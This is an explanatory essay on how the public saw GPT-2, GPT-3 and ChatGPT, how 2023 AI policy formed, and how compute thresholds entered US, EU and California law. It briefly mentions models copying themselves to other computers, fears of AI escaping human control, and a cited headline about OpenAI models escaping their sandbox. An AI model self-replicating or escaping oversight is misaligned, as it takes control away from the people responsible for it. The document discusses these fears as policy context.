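Press coverage, user numbers and opinion polls are the best evidence of how people outside the field saw the GPT models, though none measures perception very well. Coverage reflects what editors thought worth printing, people can use a product without liking it, and most polls are about AI in general. Specialists and the public saw the models differently, especially GPT-2.

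### GPT-2 and the headlines about danger

In February 2019, OpenAI listed ways someone could misuse a program like GPT-2, such as writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, and mass-producing spam or abusive posts. It withheld the larger versions of the model, the training text and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to give the field more time to discuss what to do about such systems.

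OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so a wave of stories appeared on the same day. According to the technology news site The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it had meant only that it wasn't sure GPT-2 was safe, not that the model was definitely dangerous, and that its concern was with text generators in general. Little of this came through in the headlines. The Guardian ran "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse", and Wired ran "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", according to a critique on Zeus News.

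Many researchers were annoyed. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) quotes Zachary Lipton, who thought OpenAI had applied "now-standard tools" to an interesting new collection of text and got an impressive model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had early access to the results while no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, jokingly asked whether people should stop making babies, since every new human can spread fake news too.

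In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed that there was no real algorithmic leap but thought the academics had missed the point. Every layperson Howard had spoken to reacted with "stunned amazement", and public discussion of automated disinformation began only once OpenAI showed what was possible.

Howard was less sure about withholding the model. Training a copy would take roughly 80 chips for a month and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but many of the people who might build defenses could not. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore give a couple of months' warning but leave the defenders worse equipped. Howard reached no verdict, but The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that AI research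 can't progress sustainably unless developers consider how people will misuse what they release.

OpenAI then moved to what it called a staged release. It published a version about a quarter of the full size in May and one about half the full size in August, and shared the larger models with selected partners before releasing them publicly. It released the full model in November, with a summary of its own and its partners' findings.

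Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The quarter-size model scored 6.07, the half-size model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Since the last doubling in size had raised the score so little, OpenAI felt more comfortable releasing the full version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

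OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, then among 10,000 articles, of which 100 came from GPT-2, it would catch 95 of the GPT-2 articles and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, because for nine months most people could get only the smaller versions, and anyone misusing them had good reason to hide it. It is also weak evidence that the staged release prevented harm. OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, and those had not led to any obvious disaster either.

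### GPT-3 and the Guardian essay

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an interface that let programmers send text to the model from their own software and get a continuation back. It did not publish the model's parameters. At first, it gave access only to people who had applied, and most other people saw GPT-3's writing only when someone with access shared it.

The most widely read example of GPT-3's writing was an opinion piece that The Guardian published on 8 September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The essay assured readers that AI had no wish to harm them, but that position came from the instructions. They asked for about 500 words on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI" and supplied an introduction in which the supposed author said it was an artificial intelligence.

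Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to generate eight essays from the same instructions, and The Guardian's editors combined parts of them into one. They disclosed this in a note below the text but did not publish the originals. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) argued that readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the result was GPT-3's work rather than the editors'. Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the method to cutting lines out of spam emails, pasting them together and claiming the spammers had written *Hamlet*.

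Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who commissioned the piece, defended it in an interview with Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists (Tobitt, 2020, *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*). She said she wanted to show the range of styles and arguments the model had produced, and that she had edited the piece as she would edit any writer's work. She considered it representative of the best that GPT-3 could do. That is probably right, but a model's best output can be very different from its typical output. If a good passage turns up in only 30 percent of attempts, an editor with eight attempts to choose from has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.7⁸ is 0.94.

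The GPT-2 announcement had a milder form of the same problem, in that readers who skipped the notes got a flattering impression of the model. OpenAI picked the published samples by hand, and disclosed that even on familiar topics such as Brexit, the model wrote something reasonable only about half the time.

Tobitt reports that people shared the Guardian essay more than 46,000 times and that it reached the site's ten most-read articles. Porr had already got a blog post written by GPT-3 to the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. GPT-3 was therefore well known in technical circles, but probably not far beyond them. Pew Research Center reported in 2023 that even in December 2022, after ChatGPT's launch, only 26 percent of Americans had heard a lot about AI of any kind. The share who knew GPT-3 by name in 2020 must have been much smaller.

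### ChatGPT's uptake

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, reached a million users in five days and 100 million monthly users in two months, according to Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors. Neither figure was audited. Altman announced the first online, and the second is usually traced to analysts at UBS, who estimated it from web traffic. Such an estimate can easily count a person twice if they use both a phone and a laptop.

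Surveys provide a rough check. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, give Pew's figures for the share of American adults who report using ChatGPT:

| Year | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% |
| 2024 | 23% |
| 2025 | 34% |
| 2026 | 44% |

The 18 percent of US adults who had used ChatGPT in 2023 amounted to about 47 million people. That makes 100 million users worldwide plausible but does not confirm it, because the survey covers only the United States and counts anyone who had tried ChatGPT even once. Part of the most recent increase may come from a change in the question. Until 2025, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, and in 2026 it asked about several chatbots together.

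In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could use free of charge in a chat window and which ran on a model post-trained for conversation. A new increase in scale does not explain its reception, since developers had been able to pay to use a GPT-3.5 model for eight months. Most people had not noticed the much larger increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

OpenAI made all these changes at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In the same week, it began selling developers text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback. That model cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens and users had to reach it through the developer tools, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed it. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT would have overshadowed almost any other release that week, but it suggests that the free chat window accounted for most of the difference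 in public attention. Post-training was still probably necessary, because a chatbot that followed requests as unreliably as the original GPT-3 would not have kept many of its visitors.

### The 100-trillion-parameter rumor

In the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, an older picture spread on social media. It showed a small circle for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, beside an enormous one for GPT-4, with 100 trillion. Two versions of the picture drew about 5 million views on Twitter.

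The number came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the AI chip company Cerebras. In August 2021 he told Wired, citing conversations with OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. The next month, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge repeated the claim and got about 100,000 views. *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, a later article by the same writer, describes how the claim had changed in the retelling. The headline had turned Feldman's "about 100 trillion" into a flat statement, and "several years" had become "a few years".

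Altman denied the number at an online meeting soon after that article appeared, but asked the audience not to share what he said. The newsletter's writer published a correction in April 2022 and added a warning to the original article. These did little to stop the claim from spreading once ChatGPT had made GPT-4 a popular subject. In January 2023, in an interview with the events company StrictlyVC, Altman called the claim "complete bullshit", as Futurism reports. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

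A rough compute estimate should have made people doubt that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters. Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a dense model of that size would have needed about 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, even if OpenAI had trained it on as little text per parameter as GPT-3. A sparse mixture-of-experts model could have needed much less, but few of the people sharing the picture were thinking about such models.

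One viral post claimed that GPT-4 would "make ChatGPT look like a toy" and supported this with only the two parameter counts. Readers had some reason to find that persuasive, since GPT-3 had been far larger than GPT-2 and clearly better, and OpenAI had prominently featured the parameter count when announcing both models. A single large number is also much easier to draw than a set of exam results. The 5 million views of the post's picture suggest that parameter count had become a popular shorthand for a model's power, though they don't show how many people believed the post.

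After GPT-4 came out, Altman compared interest in parameter counts to the gigahertz race of the 1990s and early 2000s, when chip makers competed on clock speed (TechSpot, *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). The comparison is a good one, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, which had just stopped publishing its parameter counts.

### What the polls asked

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, 38 percent were more concerned. In the next poll, of 11,201 adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023, 52 percent were more concerned, 36 percent felt both equally and 10 percent were more excited. With a sample that large, the 14-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

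ChatGPT was already out when Pew took the first poll, so the rise happened over the following eight months, which included the release of GPT-4, heavy press coverage and public warnings from AI researchers. The timing fits the idea that the new chatbots worried people, but the polls can't separate the effects of these events.

Greater awareness of AI doesn't fully explain the rise in public concern. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew from 26 to 33 percent. Even if all of those newly informed people had gone from unconcerned to concerned, they would account for only half of the increase in concern. Direct experience with ChatGPT can't be the main explanation either. In 2023, 18 percent of adults had used ChatGPT and 52 percent were mostly concerned about AI, so at least 34 percent were concerned without having tried it. Most of the worried people had learned about the technology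 from the news, from other people or from other AI products.

In 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Its poll sampled 2,140 adults and had a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Earlier that year, Gottfried and colleagues had found 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) had found 71 percent in May.

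| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | not given | 2% | not given |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | not given |

The polls in the table offered different answers, so the figures are not reliable evidence of a rise in the spring and a fall by the autumn. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. In AP-NORC's poll, the three answers about speed add up to 99 percent. If Pew's unsure respondents are excluded, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly becomes 75 percent, well above AP-NORC's 64. Opinion may have softened between February and September, or the different lists of answers may explain the whole gap. The 52 percent from 2023 and the 64 percent from 2026 are not comparable either,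 because a person can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think its pace is about right.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it was getting worse, and that a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. These are averages for age groups, so they do not prove that the heaviest users are the most worried.

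A better test of whether ChatGPT changed people's minds would be to survey the same people before and after they first used it, and compare them with similar people who never did. Some doubt would remain, because people who choose to try a chatbot probably differ from those who don't. By the autumn of 2026, people also had many other reasons to think AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions calls for a slowdown from AI companies' leaders, fears of models escaping human control, and election campaigns in which data centers had become a major issue. Democrats were also much more likely than Republicans to answer "too fast", by 76 percent to 54, though both groups had seen the same chatbots.

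## From public attention to policy in 2023

A popular explanation of the AI policy of 2023 is that models had become much more capable, the public and officials noticed, and their attention moved governments to act. Test results support the first claim, and ChatGPT's rapid uptake shows that the public noticed. Whether this attention moved governments to act is much harder to test. They might have acted anyway because they were already preparing laws, campaigners pressed them, or AI companies wanted rules that suited them.

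### A letter, an order and a hearing

The first widely publicized demand came from outside government. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, dated its open letter 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, and liability for harm that AI causes.

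Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and founder of the Quebec institute Mila, co-signed the open letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The number of signatures has since passed 31,000.

The letter based its case for a pause partly on GPT-4's abilities. Its footnotes cite OpenAI's technical report and Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" as evidence that AI could now compete with people at general tasks. But the letter didn't explain how to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4. A lab planning a model with less training compute than GPT-4 but better post-training could not have known whether the pause applied to that model. No government imposed a moratorium.

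Italy did stop one product, for different reasons. On 30 March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the Garante opened an urgent investigation after "vast media coverage" of ChatGPT and a leak of users' data and chat queries. The Garante's own *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) also traces the inquiry to press reports, specifically about a technical fault on 20 March.

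The Garante complained that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about people, and did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) describes the conditions the regulator set on 12 April for lifting the order, which included a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web to tell people how OpenAI used their data for training.

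This is good evidence that attention can prompt official action, but the action had little to do with capability. A weaker chatbot with as many users would have raised the same complaints, and it would probably have made more false statements about people. The Garante could also act without a new law, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, which Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts as Europe's only final penalty of this kind over generative AI. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

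In Washington, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, then said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not "burst into public consciousness", as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records. In May 2022, GPT-3 was already two years old and OpenAI had been selling a GPT-3.5 model for two months. Hawley's remark is the most direct statement by an official that public attention mattered, and it is fairly credible, since a senator gains little by suggesting that Congress had to wait for the public to notice.

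The senators and their staff had also tried the tools. Senator Mazie Hirono's office had asked an AI program for a song in the style of the Korean band BTS and a speech in her own style about a Supreme Court decision. In 2020, a Senate aide who wanted to try GPT-3 would have had to apply to OpenAI for access.

Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. When Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the models it covered, Altman said the easiest threshold would be an amount of training compute. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, but thought it would be harder to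 define. He told Hirono that the license was meant for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time.

Lindsey Graham compared the idea to the license needed to build a nuclear power plant. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, disagreed and wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses of AI. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a new agency. But PBS News' *Watch live* reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress did not write them. In 2026, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still described states as legislating without a federal framework.

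### Promises and declarations

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not include a call for a pause in training, so the leaders of AI companies could sign it without changing their plans.

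The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Campaigners were citing public worry in support of warnings that also added to it, so it is difficult to treat advocacy and public opinion as separate causes.

On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, and to study bias and privacy. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought the announcement notable because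 it explicitly targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited commitments that mention particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Like the pause letter, the document had no test for "more powerful". CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, pointed out that this limit excluded GPT-4 itself and everything less capable, so the promise of outside testing did not cover the models people were using. The privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the White House had also not explained how anyone would hold the companies to their commitments.

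Britain then hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day, plus some narrow systems with comparably harmful abilities. This definition, unlike the White House's, covered GPT-4. The governments said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, partly because the models' capabilities were poorly understood and hard to predict.

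The declaration created no legal duties. A smaller group, which did not include China, went slightly further and agreed with ten companies to work together on testing the next generation of models. UK government (2023) lists the participants.

### Laws already under way

The European Union began working on rules for general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI by use, so software that screens job applicants would face much stricter rules than a spam filter. The draft had no rules for models without a fixed purpose, although GPT-3 had been out for 11 months. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* attributes the omission to limited public awareness of such models at the time.

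Some people were already calling for rules in August 2021. The member states' governments negotiate in the Council, whose presidency rotates every six months. Slovenia, which held it in late 2021, added an Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would bring duties only if the specific application fell under the Act. France, which held the presidency next, proposed some duties for general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways.

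National officials discussed the French text on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Officials in Brussels were therefore debating rules for this technology almost exactly a year before the hearing, which Hawley thought would have been impossible a year earlier. The Council of the EU (2022) announced its common position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's launch and too soon for the launch to have shaped it.

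The European Parliament adopted its text in June 2023, so its members had about six months to react to ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems. Parliament's Article 28b set requirements for foundation models, the large models on which companies build many different products, according to a note from the Council of the EU. ChatGPT probably made these rules more urgent and ambitious, but the Council had already decided to regulate general-purpose AI.

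The two institutions then had to agree on one text. Spain, which held the presidency in late 2023, proposed tiered rules that would be stricter for "high-impact" foundation models. Several governments, including France and Germany, opposed this, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* reports that France wanted "regulated self-regulation" and that Germany and Italy had backed it in an unofficial paper.

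Italy's position does not fit easily with the theory that attention drives regulation. Its regulator acted quickly against ChatGPT in March, but by November its government was supporting lighter rules for the models behind such products. The regulator is independent of the government, so the two positions are not contradictory, but the government's choice still needs explaining. Industrial interest is a likely motive, at least for France, where the start-up Mistral was building its own models.

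Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes duties for all general-purpose models and additional duties for models that carry "systemic risks". The governments that wanted self-regulation failed to keep binding rules for these models out of the law.

China had acted even earlier, becoming the first country with detailed, binding AI rules in 2021 and 2022. The rules first covered algorithms that recommend content, then "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated text, images and sound. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) names face-swap apps and investigative journalism among the influences on these rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) treats the 2023 rules on generative AI as the next in this series, with control of information as a central goal.

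The deep synthesis rules, which China began enforcing in January 2023, already required providers to label generated content and obtain training data lawfully. According to The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023), the draft that followed in April added a government security assessment for every new product. The final Interim Measures appeared on 10 July and, according to Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls three months from draft to final text unusually quick. The new chatbots may well explain the hurry, but China already had officials, procedures and rules in place.

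| Action in 2023 | What existed before ChatGPT | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | The data protection law it applied | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures | Two earlier sets of AI rules | Yes |
| General-purpose rules in the EU AI Act | Council drafts from 2021 and 2022 | Yes, once the Act took effect |
| Licensing proposal in the US Senate | No comparable federal system | Never became law |
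| White House commitments | No comparable agreement | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | No earlier summit of the kind | No |

In these six cases, binding rules came from governments that already had a law in force or in preparation. Governments that started after ChatGPT's release got non-binding promises and declarations. The US executive order of October 2023 is a partial exception, because it placed some reporting duties on developers without waiting for Congress. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a year of intense attention was long enough to speed up or redirect a law, but not to create a new one.

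### GPT-3 and the rival explanations

Scale alone does not explain why governments acted. GPT-3 brought a larger rise in training compute than GPT-4 did, yet it led to no international summit and no Senate hearing like the one in May 2023. The Commission left general-purpose models out of its draft in spring 2021. The first European steps to address such models came 15 months after GPT-3's announcement and concerned a whole class of systems.

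The comparison shows that scale alone was not enough, but GPT-3 also differed from GPT-4 in other ways. It was much less capable, and few people could use it. OpenAI also announced it in May 2020, when most governments were preoccupied with the COVID-19 pandemic.

Access and capability are easier to separate in the case of ChatGPT, because the biggest change was in who could use the technology. At the Senate hearing, Alex Padilla said that generative AI's user interface and output made it feel tangible to the public. Gary Marcus argued for a safety review before a company introduces something to a hundred million people, an argument more about reach than ability. Access therefore seems to best explain why so much happened in 2023. GPT-4's abilities more strongly influenced what people wanted to regulate, since both the pause letter and the White House used the model as their dividing line.

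Organized advocacy explains the timing less well, because the arguments had been available for years. The pause letter cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a 2016 edition, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, from 2019. Campaigners may still have influenced the content of the policies. The letter and the White House commitments four months later both include watermarking and outside scrutiny. But Altman had also proposed independent audits, and OpenAI was one of the companies making the commitments. Showing that campaigners caused the overlap would require evidence from the people who drafted the commitments, such as early versions or meeting records.

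Companies took part in nearly all of these events. Their leaders met Vice President Kamala Harris in May, testified in the Senate, made the July commitments and sat with heads of government at Bletchley. They did not all want the same policies, as Altman's disagreement with Montgomery showed. The licensing agency that OpenAI asked for was never created, which is evidence that the leading company did not simply get the rules it wanted.

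Lobbying is better at explaining why many of the results were mild. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls the treatment of foundation models one of the most heavily lobbied topics in the European negotiations. The later record of the American states also fits. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. In 2024, after strong opposition from industry, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. A year later he signed a lighter bill from the same senator, which mainly requires developers to disclose their safety precautions.

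The senators kept bringing up social media. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act on it in time, and Chris Coons warned against being as late again. This regret may explain why politicians from both parties were willing to discuss a licensing agency for a product less than six months old. But they had already felt it for years by 2022, so something else must have led them to apply it to AI.

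Events since 2023 count against a simple version of the attention theory, which would predict steadily stricter policy as models improved enormously and many more people used them. Policy evidently also depended a great deal on who held office. According to CSIS, the Trump administration promoted deregulation and opposed state AI laws. Governments also renamed the summits, from "AI Safety" in 2023 to "AI Action" in 2025 and "AI Impact" in 2026.

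A model's sudden new capability could still get the same administration's attention even if few people had used the model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release, though the order it issued in June was voluntary. Public access to a free chatbot was probably decisive in 2023, but hardly any of the public had used Mythos when it alarmed officials.

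### Present harms and future ones

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, is the first reference in the pause letter, cited as evidence of AI's "profound risks". They and other critics of the letter argued that talk of immensely powerful future AI drew attention away from harm that existing systems were causing, and that it favored the large firms building those systems.

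The documents of 2023 give this argument some support. The White House's testing commitment did not cover any model then on sale, and the license Altman proposed was for future systems. The Bletchley Declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness, but its agenda for further work is about frontier risk. At the hearing, Montgomery made the related point that setting up a new agency could slow action on existing risks.

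Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, replied in the center's press release that governments should deal with both. He listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and argued that the world should build safeguards before it needs them, as it had failed to do for pandemics. The rest of the record supports his reply better than the White House document does. Italy's order dealt entirely with present problems. Talk of the distant future didn't crowd out present harms at the Senate hearing either, where senators spent much of their time on elections, fraud, copyright, local newspapers and languages other than English, even though they had witnesses ready to discuss self-replicating AI.

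The charge of favoring large firms is harder to answer. Altman said that a license should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers below the threshold, and in principle the burden would have fallen on the biggest developers. But a start-up trying to overtake OpenAI would also have had to cross that threshold, and would then have needed a license that OpenAI had not needed for GPT-4. Marcus's preferred template, the approval process for new drugs, has the same drawback. Few people would abolish drug approval for that reason, but people have long experience of the harm unsafe drugs do, and nobody had comparable experience with the models Altman wanted to license.

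## Compute thresholds: how a measure of scale became a legal test

In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to senators that a law could identify the models it covered by their training compute. By the end of the year, two legal texts included such a test. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, on which negotiators reached a deal in December, set one of 10²⁵. GPT-4's estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about double the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

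### What the two thresholds triggered

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the US order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid it by switching to a different number format. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

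A company had to tell the government if it was training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold. It also had to report how it protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. It did not need permission to train the model, and the government could not stop the training because of a test result.

As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data, came out a month later, but xAI would probably have had to report it earlier because the order covered training in progress.

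Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against attack.

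A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its parameter count, its training data and how many people use it.

The European duties began to apply in August 2025, with the threshold still at 10²⁵. The Commission can change the number without a new Act, but it seems not to have done so since.

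Outsiders can't be quite certain whether even GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold, because the low end of Epoch AI's estimate falls just below it. OpenAI knows the real figure. A threshold like this depends on developers counting their compute honestly, at least until someone checks.

### Where the numbers came from

Officials left little public record of why they chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker looked for an explanation and reports in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that none of the policies justified its number over a larger or smaller one. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) calls the American figure arbitrary.

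The figure predates the order, though. Gupta and colleagues' own table of definitions lists 10²⁶ for "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper by Anderljung and others published in July 2023, three months before the order. Policy researchers were already discussing the number, so the drafters could have taken it from them, but this does not explain what the drafters expected to happen at 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler later offered a rationale that fits both thresholds. In mid-2024 they put the training compute of the most advanced models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A threshold at the top of that range, like the US one, catches only models larger than any yet built, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A threshold at the bottom, like the EU's, also catches the best existing models, so a regulator can check what companies say about them.

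Convenience probably played a part too, since 10²⁵ is the nearest power of ten that would cover GPT-4 and 10²⁶ is the nearest that would exempt it. Training compute grew 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and at that rate the tenfold gap between the two thresholds takes about 18 months to cross.

### State laws in the United States

California came close to a much stricter law. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way to shut the models down. CSIS adds that the bill would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

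Opponents described the bill as a ban or a licensing system, but according to a California Assembly analysis it was neither. The bill would have allowed developers to train models above the threshold, and would have prohibited using or releasing them only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous economic damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

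A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶. A developer that exceeds that threshold is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue as well is a "large frontier developer". Legislators added the revenue test for the sake of start-ups. A committee first proposed setting it at $100 million, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis.

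Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore applies at least as much to the law he signed, which puts its heaviest duties on an even narrower group. The larger change was in developers' duties, as SB 53 has no mandatory outside audit or shutdown requirement. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute test have a lighter duty to publish, according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025. Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

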